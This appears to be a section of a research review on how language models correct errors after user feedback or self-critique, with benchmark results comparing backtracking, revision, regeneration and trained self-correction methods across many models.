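A model's next answer may be wrong even when the feedback is correct and precise. If they get exact feedback several times, the strongest models of 2026 nearly always satisfy requirements that a program can check. Weaker models often fail, and on some tasks even the strongest need several rounds.

### Backtracking from a known error

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested correction separately from error-finding. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, all written by Google's PaLM 2, and labelled the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. In one solution, which sorted four words alphabetically, the model left out "hypochlorite" at step 4. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where the errors were, but GPT-4, the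 best model tested, correctly located the error or recognised that there was none only 52.9% of the time.

The researchers then used the known locations to repair PaLM 2's solutions by backtracking:

1. The model writes a solution, always choosing the most probable token.
2. The software deletes the first wrong step and everything after it.
3. The model writes the missing step eight times with random sampling, and the software looks for a version that differs from the deleted one.
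4. The model finishes the solution from there, again choosing the most probable tokens.

In backtracking, the model rewrites the step with neither the wrong version nor any feedback in its context, so it can't copy the error or misinterpret the feedback. Backtracking is therefore closer to regeneration than to revision, except that it keeps the correct text before the error.

The table compares backtracking from the true location of the error with backtracking from a random location. It includes right answers because some solutions reached them despite a faulty step, and the software backtracked on those solutions too.

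| Task | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |
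| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |

Backtracking to the known location of an error corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as backtracking to a guessed location. But 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the location was known, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The new step could also be wrong, or the model could make another mistake later, and the researchers backtracked only once.

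Starting accuracy matters here too. On the shuffled-objects task, these rates would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. That loss would disappear if users complained only about wrong answers.

Revision can help even when some of the error locations given to the model are wrong. When the researchers mixed in wrong locations, the model still corrected a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled on most tasks, as long as about 60% to 70% of the locations were right.

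### Critiques that don't lead to the right answer

In a chat, the model usually has to read the feedback and act on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this under favourable conditions. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer and, if available, a worked solution. Software masked the final answer in the critique. The model then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the critiques of them in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

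Llama 4 Maverick solved more problems when it received detailed critiques than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. After ten rounds, it had solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems with detailed critiques, compared with about 47% without them. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, it solved 96.5% with them and 85.9% without.

However, progress slowed after two to four rounds. The researchers estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received. The best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ended 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. The researchers then used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the causes of Claude's remaining failures on four of the nine tasks. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, 63% to 100% of these failures were attributed to the model not following a sound critique.

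The researchers tested four explanations, and none accounted for the pattern:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model was too confident in its first answer | Average probability of the answer's tokens | Didn't predict how much accuracy improved |
| Familiar subjects are harder to correct | Wikipedia page views for the subjects and answers of questions | No consistent pattern |
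| The problem takes too many steps | Five-digit and six-digit multiplication | Accuracy improved more on the longer problems |
| The same questions defeat every model | Share of failed questions that three Llama models all failed | 36% on AIME, 7% on GPQA, under 1% on five-digit multiplication |

Part of the problem was that models repeated earlier answers. The Llama models used greedy decoding, and raising the temperature in each round barely helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any the model had already given helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the estimated level.

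Some of these failures may occur more because the models can't do the task than because they ignore the feedback. In one task, the models had to multiply five-digit numbers in base 16. The masking left the intermediate products visible, so the models mainly had to add them up, yet no model got more than 20% of the problems right.

Other critiques gave the model little reason to change its answer. When Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, it chose wheat and cited the work of Norman Borlaug. The critique hinted that another cereal came first but didn't name one or offer any evidence, and the model chose wheat again. A model that changed its answer on such weak grounds might also give up correct answers when users were mistaken.

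Models do much better when the feedback spells out what the answer should contain. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 problems, including law essays and maths, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. After each attempt, the model received the requirements it had missed. Most proprietary and large open models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%, while the small Llama-3.1-8B gained 28.7 points. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so telling a model which requirement it had missed could come close to telling it the fix.

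### Exact feedback over several rounds

Critiques written by a model can be wrong or vague. Another group, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, avoided this problem by using only requirements that a program can check. They tested 19 models on 480 cases of each of three kinds:

- **Exact length:** The text must have a set number of words and include certain words or phrases.
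- **Lexical:** Given words must appear, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional:** The text must have a set number of sentences and either avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation. In a length task, it gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The model could revise its draft up to eight times. The table shows how often eight of the models met all the requirements.

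| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
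| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The strongest systems almost always succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed only three of about 1,440 cases.

The models often needed several rounds to reach an exact length, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the right length and phrases in 5.2% of first drafts, 32.4% of drafts after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. Claude Opus 5 rose from 7.3% to 42.4% with its first revision. A real user would have to count the words and report the difference each time.

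Model size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, matched or beat several much newer and larger ones. Its advantage came from how it revised rather than from better first drafts. The researchers tested this by giving identical drafts to different models in 240 length cases. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded 76.2% of the time and three other small models between 12.9% and 33.8%. Llama succeeded with 81.2% to 85.4% of the other models' drafts, while those models succeeded with 8.3% to 25.4% of their own.

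The researchers asked models to add or remove between 1 and 50 words in a single edit and counted the actual change. Llama changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time, but 21.1% of its edits left the text further from the target length, mostly by overshooting. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged about half the time.

### Returning to earlier drafts

In most failed runs, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. This happened in 84.8% of the failed length runs, 78.7% of the lexical ones and 90.2% of the compositional ones. About half or more of the failed runs of each kind ended with three identical drafts in a row. When the researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded.

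To test whether the earlier dialogue kept the repetition going, the researchers took runs in which the model had just repeated a draft and continued each one in two ways, one with the whole dialogue in the model's context and the other with only the task, the current draft and the latest list of violations.

| Model, length tasks | Increase in new drafts at the next step with the short prompt | Final success, whole dialogue | Final success, short prompt |
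|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2 points | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 49.2 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

The short prompt often stopped the repetition, but most runs still failed. With three other models on lexical and compositional tasks, its effect on how often they produced new drafts ranged from a drop of 60.6 points to a rise of 36.0, and final success usually changed little. Old dialogue can therefore keep some models repeating themselves, but removing it doesn't give a model the skill to finish the task. The short prompt still contained the faulty draft, so the experiment doesn't show what a fresh start would achieve.

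### Requests the user has withdrawn or replaced

Old content can mislead a model even after the user has explicitly set it aside. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with 414 tasks that a simulated user revealed a piece at a time. In one, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound. Partway through, the user suggests two bags instead. The correct total is still $300 if the user then withdraws the suggestion, but becomes $150 if the user confirms it.

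| What happens partway through the conversation | Average accuracy of eight models |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 55.4% |
| The user asks two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| The user suggests a change and confirms it | 49.9% |
| The user suggests a change and withdraws it | 47.4% |

Suggesting a change and then withdrawing it lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. Clarifying questions alone lowered it by 4.4, so only part of the drop came from the suggestion itself. The drop also grew with repetition. In a test of four models, accuracy fell by 20.8 points after four withdrawn suggestions and by 8.1 after four rounds of clarification.

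The researchers then looked at tasks that a model solved in the uninterrupted conversation but got wrong after a change, this time across ten models. Rejected content appeared in 446 of the 748 new errors (59.6%) after a withdrawn change, and replaced content appeared in 201 of the 649 (31.0%) after a confirmed change. The count included explanations and code comments, so some answers may have mentioned the old content without using it.

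In other cases, the model clearly used a value the user had rejected. In one task, the model had to work out how much more one person earns than another if each does 20 jobs, at $0.80 and $0.50 a job. The user suggested raising the higher rate to $0.90 and then rejected the idea, but GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 and answered $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake when it kept calculating a car payment as 20% of a paycheck after the user had changed it to 21%.

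The old content in these cases came from the user, but a model's own rejected answer can do similar harm because it stays in the context after the user complains. The model has to give the complaint enough weight to override the old answer, and it may do so in one step but not in another.

Recognising that a draft is wrong doesn't always enable a model to correct it. When Cheng and colleagues isolated cases in which a model had correctly judged a draft wrong before answering, two Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than when it started afresh. Its accuracy also fell gradually when it repeatedly refined its own answers, whereas taking the most common of several independent answers raised it.

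### Choosing what the model sees

A system can also keep only the useful parts of a wrong answer, rather than keep the whole conversation or return to the original prompt. In one method Cheng and colleagues tried, the model wrote a general plan from the question alone, then used it to pick out the correct and useful steps in a wrong draft. On the HMMT 2025 problems, Nemotron-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both did much better with the filtered draft than with the whole one. Nemotron-32B scored 92.0%, which was higher than its score with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B scored only 45.8% and did better starting fresh. Filtering also at least doubled the computation.

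Training can also help. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft wrong. When shown a wrong draft, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had originally scored without a draft. But the training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

A system could also merge the user's correction into the request and generate a new answer from the merged request. "A pasta recipe" followed by "it should be vegan" would become "a vegan pasta recipe". Like Feedback-Triggered Regeneration, this leaves out the rejected answer, but it keeps what the user said. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest why it might work. The eight models averaged 90.9% when a single message stated the changed task directly, and 85.1% when the message gave the old version and then changed it. In the conversation with a confirmed change, they averaged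 49.9%, mostly because the details were spread over several turns. None of these experiments rewrote a request after a complaint about the model's own answer, and a system could misread the complaint while rewriting the request.

A system may not need its older answers to revise its latest one. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that 36.4% of user messages in real multi-turn conversations made sense on their own. Keeping only the latest exchange, or replacing the model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, often preserved quality while using about an eighth of the context.

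Revision suits a complaint about particular words in a mostly good answer, especially if the model is good at acting on precise feedback. If the system knows where the error starts, backtracking can keep the text before it, and a direct edit by the user can also supply the fix. If the model keeps returning to drafts the user has rejected, a fresh attempt is probably better. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang and colleagues studied runs with a length requirement that were still failing after four revisions. They estimated that the odds of later success were about a twentieth as high for a run made up entirely of repeated drafts as for a similar run with none. Repetition may not have caused the failures, but software can easily detect a repeated draft and use it as a cue to stop revising.

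## Letting the model find and correct its own errors

Users can give feedback only after they read an answer, and most wrong answers never get any. Self-critique needs no user and can run before anyone sees the answer. The model may also have evidence that the user lacks. If a booking tool returns an error, the message is in the model's context even when the user's screen doesn't show it. The model can also reread its output and find that a database command deletes every account, whether or not the user could have noticed.

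Models can be good at finding and correcting errors. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers and gave Gemini-3-Flash a general instruction to look for gaps and inaccuracies, it fixed 86.3% of the planted errors. But every answer in that test was faulty, so the test couldn't measure how often the model would damage a good one.

### Critique and rewriting

The best-known procedure comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does all the work:

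1. The model answers the request.
2. A second prompt asks it for feedback on the answer.
3. A third prompt shows it the request, its earlier answers and the feedback, and asks for a better answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model indicates that nothing more needs changing, or for at most four rounds.

The prompts contain worked examples of specific, practical feedback. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback might identify the loop as slow and suggest the formula N(N + 1)/2.

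| Task | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses (share preferred) | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Sentences that must include 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School maths problems | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Self-Refine helped a great deal with open-ended writing but hardly at all with maths. ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the maths problems at first, yet when giving feedback it approved 94% of its answers, which must include at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, Self-Refine improved maths scores by more than 5 points.

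Li and colleagues compared Feedback-Triggered Regeneration with two much shorter prompts. The Critic prompt tells the model to "find problems" with its answer and improve it, which presupposes that there are problems. The If-or-Else prompt tells the model to keep its answer if it is "very confident" and otherwise to update it, which works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Why self-critique might fail

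The argument against self-critique is that it works only if the model detects the error, then either locates it or reaches the right answer some other way, and also leaves correct answers alone. The formula for imperfect complaints still applies when the model replaces the user, with s as the share of wrong answers the model flags and f as the share of right answers it flags.

A model usually rereads its answer with the same knowledge that produced it, whereas a user can check a price against a receipt. If the model took "20% off" to mean £20 off, it may well make the same mistake when it rereads. But checking can be easier than solving, and a model that wrote 36 × 2 = 62 by chance will probably get 72 when it repeats the multiplication.

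In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that leading models struggled to identify the first wrong step in students' solutions even when they could see a reference solution. The models did better if they first wrote a corrected version of the student's solution, which stayed closer to the student's method than the reference solution did.

### Early tests without outside feedback

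In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. The last column of the table gives results for runs in which they used ground-truth labels to stop the process as soon as an answer was right.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping with labels |
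|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often looked relevant. Asking the model to look for problems could therefore push it towards one of them.

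Some of the earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used labels in this way. Huang and colleagues objected that anyone who already has the right answers has little reason to ask a model. A user's complaint partly meets this objection, because a user can judge an output wrong without knowing the full answer, though that judgment is unreliable.

They also challenged Self-Refine's result on writing sentences that must include many given concepts. The feedback prompt had explained the task more fully than the initial prompt. When they put the fuller instructions in the initial prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

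*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction works with unbiased prompts and a temperature of zero. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues had set it to zero for Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and both models still lost accuracy after self-correction.

Li and colleagues found similar results for small open models in 2025. Llama3-3B solved 77.4% of the GSM8K school maths problems at first, 48.5% after the Critic prompt and 39.4% after the If-or-Else prompt. Across six models and three sets of problems, the two prompts lowered accuracy in 35 of 36 cases and left it unchanged in the other.

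### Detection and correction as separate abilities

Li tested three older models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and found that a model can correct an error without having detected it. For each wrong answer, Li asked the model whether its solution was correct and, separately, asked it to check and fix the solution. In another test, Li also gave the model the location of the error, which the model itself had identified. The last column shows the results with up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

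| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected with a location | Corrected over several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude recognised a tenth of its errors but corrected more than a quarter of them, probably because solving the problem again sometimes gave the right answer. GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but corrected few of them in one attempt. These figures come only from wrong answers, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored 100% for detection.

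Giving GPT-3.5 and Claude the locations of errors made them much less successful at correcting their answers. Li writes that the locations hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight answers with a location and five without, a difference that could be due to chance. Li didn't check whether the locations were right. Wrong locations may have misled the models, or being given a location may have kept the models close to their original reasoning.

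DeepSeek had the highest accuracy, 94%, and corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. Li's explanation is plausible but not established, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors.

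### Writing the answer as separate steps

A model may locate errors more easily if its answer is divided into clear steps. Samanta and colleagues tested this with a method called Thought-ICS, in which the model writes one observation, calculation or deduction at a time. The software stops it after each step, adds the step to the context and prompts it for the next one. If the finished answer is wrong, the software numbers the steps and prompts the model to identify the first one it can't justify, without solving the problem again. The software then removes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the steps that remain. This repeats up to ten times. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines and chose a flawed approach in step 3. It first identified step 4 as the error, so step 3 stayed and led to another wrong answer. It then identified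 step 3, took a different approach from there and got the right answer, 7.

In the main experiment, the researchers used ground-truth labels to tell the model when an answer was wrong, but not where the error was. They tested eight open models on 540 questions in maths, science and common sense. For one comparison, they gave the model the same steps as continuous text and asked it to quote the faulty words. For another, they used no labels and took the most common of ten answers. The scores below combine all six sets of questions.

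| Model | First answer | Most common of ten | Quoting the error | Numbered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.4% | 47.8% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.0% | 55.7% | 54.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9% | 66.5% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.8% | 69.8% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Across the eight models, numbered steps raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points. Samanta and colleagues had reported a gain of 20–40% in the abstract of their 2026 ICML conference version, but revised that figure in December.

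Much of the advantage of numbering over quoting seems to be that the software can use more of the locations. It couldn't use 26.9% of the quoted locations, for example because the quotation didn't match the text, compared with 0.8% of the numbered ones. When both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed past the first error 25% of the time with numbers and 30% with quotations. The reference locations came from three Claude models, so they may contain mistakes.

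Locating errors accurately was valuable. Models produced a correct answer 2.7 times as often when continuing from a prefix without errors as from one with errors. Part of that difference may be because errors are easier to locate in easier problems.

The experiment doesn't show that locating the error is better than starting again, because none of the comparison methods wrote a new answer whenever the labels showed the last one was wrong. Half of the question sets were multiple choice, where a model with ten attempts and perfect feedback on whether each answer is right has many chances to reach the correct option.

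### When the model must also decide whether it is wrong

Samanta and colleagues then removed the labels. In this version, Thought-ICS-F, the model writes up to five questions about facts and calculations in its solution. It answers each one without seeing the solution, then uses the results to judge the solution. If it rejects the solution, it keeps its notes in view while it locates the error and continues from the prefix. The table shows how well the model judged its first solutions and how much accuracy changed compared with Self-Refine, which rewrites the whole solution.

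| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Change with Self-Refine | Change with Thought-ICS-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 10% | +1.3 points | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 7% | +0.2 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 8% | 0 | +3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79% | 9% | +14.8 | +15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 4% | +19.8 | +22.2 |

The two GPT-OSS models judged their own answers most accurately and improved the most. Rewriting and backtracking both worked well for them, and the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. Detecting errors therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice of method.

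The size of these gains may be misleading. The researchers had GPT-OSS write its solutions without its usual hidden reasoning so that every step would be visible, and the critique may have made up for some of that missing reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the AIME competition problems rose from 28% to 83%, but the model would probably have had less room to improve with its hidden reasoning on.

In tests with a simpler check, repeated checking also put right answers at increasing risk, because models became worse at recognising them in later rounds.

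### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Errors should be easiest to detect when the task itself provides a way to check the answer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes SAT problems, in which the model has to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. For comparison, the table also covers multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The Gemini Pro row uses Gemini 3 Pro for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.

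| Model | SAT, before and after review | Humanity's Last Exam, before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

On SAT, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Models have no comparable way to test their answers to the exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its exam answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, losing more than a quarter of the answers it had initially gotten right.

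A larger benchmark of reasoning tasks showed a similar pattern. Review tended to improve answers more on the kinds of task that two AI judges rated as easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

The word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, has no right answer to check a clue against. When critiquing its own clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed them in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so self-critique may still help with such tasks, but a model that rewrites nearly all its answers may be making them worse.

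The study didn't compare review with other ways of using the same computing time, such as taking the most common of several answers, so some of the improvement may come simply from letting the model reason for longer.

### Errors presented as someone else's

Models may also overlook an error because it appears in their own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. A judge decided whether the model had explicitly rejected the claim.

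| Model, maths problems | Only in the model's reasoning | Repeated as a user's message | Repeated as a memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

At least one of the new labels clearly improved results in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Drawing attention to the claim doesn't explain most of the effect, because repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to respond to other people's statements but gives them little practice at rejecting their own.

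Final answers hardly improved, however. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false claim, so the labels mainly affected whether they pointed it out. The researchers had also selected cases where the model hadn't objected unprompted. They had inserted the errors themselves, so the software could repeat the false claim without searching for it, whereas a system checking a real answer would have to find it first.

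### Training models to correct themselves

A model can be trained, as well as prompted, to check its work. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model over two attempts at the same problem. If training rewarded only correct answers, the model could learn to answer well the first time and then repeat that answer on the second attempt. SCoRe therefore gives a bonus when the second attempt improves on the first.

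Later reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025), check their work before giving a first answer. They learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length, which includes verifying steps and trying again. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the inserted error every time, even when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning.

Such models have less to gain from a separate critique. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 self-correction methods and found that DeepSeek-V3, which had learned from R1's reasoning, stayed close to its original accuracy on most tasks. This fits the slight losses that Tao and colleagues measured when GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 revised their answers.

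Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GPQA from 18.6% to 40.7%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the low initial score may partly reflect a problem with the prompt or the scoring. Methods that trained models specifically to correct themselves generally did worse than the prompting methods. Tie and colleagues think the likely reasons are smaller models and narrower training.

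### How current models judge their own work

The If-or-Else prompt relies on the model's confidence, which can still be a poor guide to accuracy. In a small case study, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to their writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and reported an average confidence of 67%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time and reported an average confidence of 88%.

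For five of the six models, confidence had no useful relationship with accuracy, so an instruction to keep only confident answers would have preserved many wrong ones. The study used just three texts, chosen because their style was misleading, so it shows that confidence can be a very poor guide to accuracy but not how often it is. Guessing an author's age also involves no calculation that a model could recheck.

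Current models still have plenty to correct in longer tasks. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That result doesn't show whether the models could recognise the weaknesses in their own work. But a research plan, unlike a proposed solution to a SAT formula, has no simple test that would expose a mistake.

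### Combining a complaint with self-localisation

Models have trouble recognising that an answer is wrong, but a user can tell them. The model can then look for the error, since most users who complain don't say where it is. If a user rejects a price of £49.60, for example, the software could tell the model that the price is wrong, ask it for the first step it can't justify, and backtrack from there. If the user complains again, the software can backtrack further or start afresh.

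This could save a lot of computing. In the tests without labels, GPT-OSS-120B generated about 10,900 tokens per problem after its first answer and used about 10,200 of them to decide whether that answer was right. But those checks also produced notes that helped the model correct its answer. Accuracy rose by 22.2 points when the model kept the notes and by 12.0 when it discarded them. A system might therefore run the checks after a complaint, when an error is more likely, instead of dropping them.

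The main experiment by Samanta and colleagues comes close to testing this combination, because the model was told that its answer was wrong but not where the error was. However, this feedback came from labels, so the simulated user never raised a false alarm or missed an error. The simulated user would also complain up to ten times. Real complaints would require a different prompt. The experiment's prompt states that the answer is wrong and requires a step number, so after a false alarm the model would have to delete correct work. The self-checking prompt lets the model reply that it found no error, which would protect some correct answers but also let the model dismiss valid complaints.

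Li and colleagues tested self-critique with an imperfect trigger, but didn't ask the model to locate the error. When GPT-4o chose which GSM8K answers Llama3-3B should review, accuracy still fell by 2.1 points with the Critic prompt and 3.0 with If-or-Else. Regenerating answers with the same trigger raised accuracy. For a small model like this one, knowing which answers to review wasn't enough to make self-critique useful.

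Whether a stronger model should backtrack or start again depends on how well it locates errors. Let u be its chance of success from a clean prefix. In the experiments with labels, about 65.5% of prefixes were clean, and success from the others was 2.7 times less likely, so the overall chance is roughly

0.655u + 0.345(u / 2.7) ≈ 0.78u

Backtracking is then better only if a fresh start would succeed less than 78% as often as continuing from a clean prefix. Keeping the first steps helps little if the model misread the question, but it helps more if the model made a mistake late in a long calculation, because much more of the earlier work is correct.
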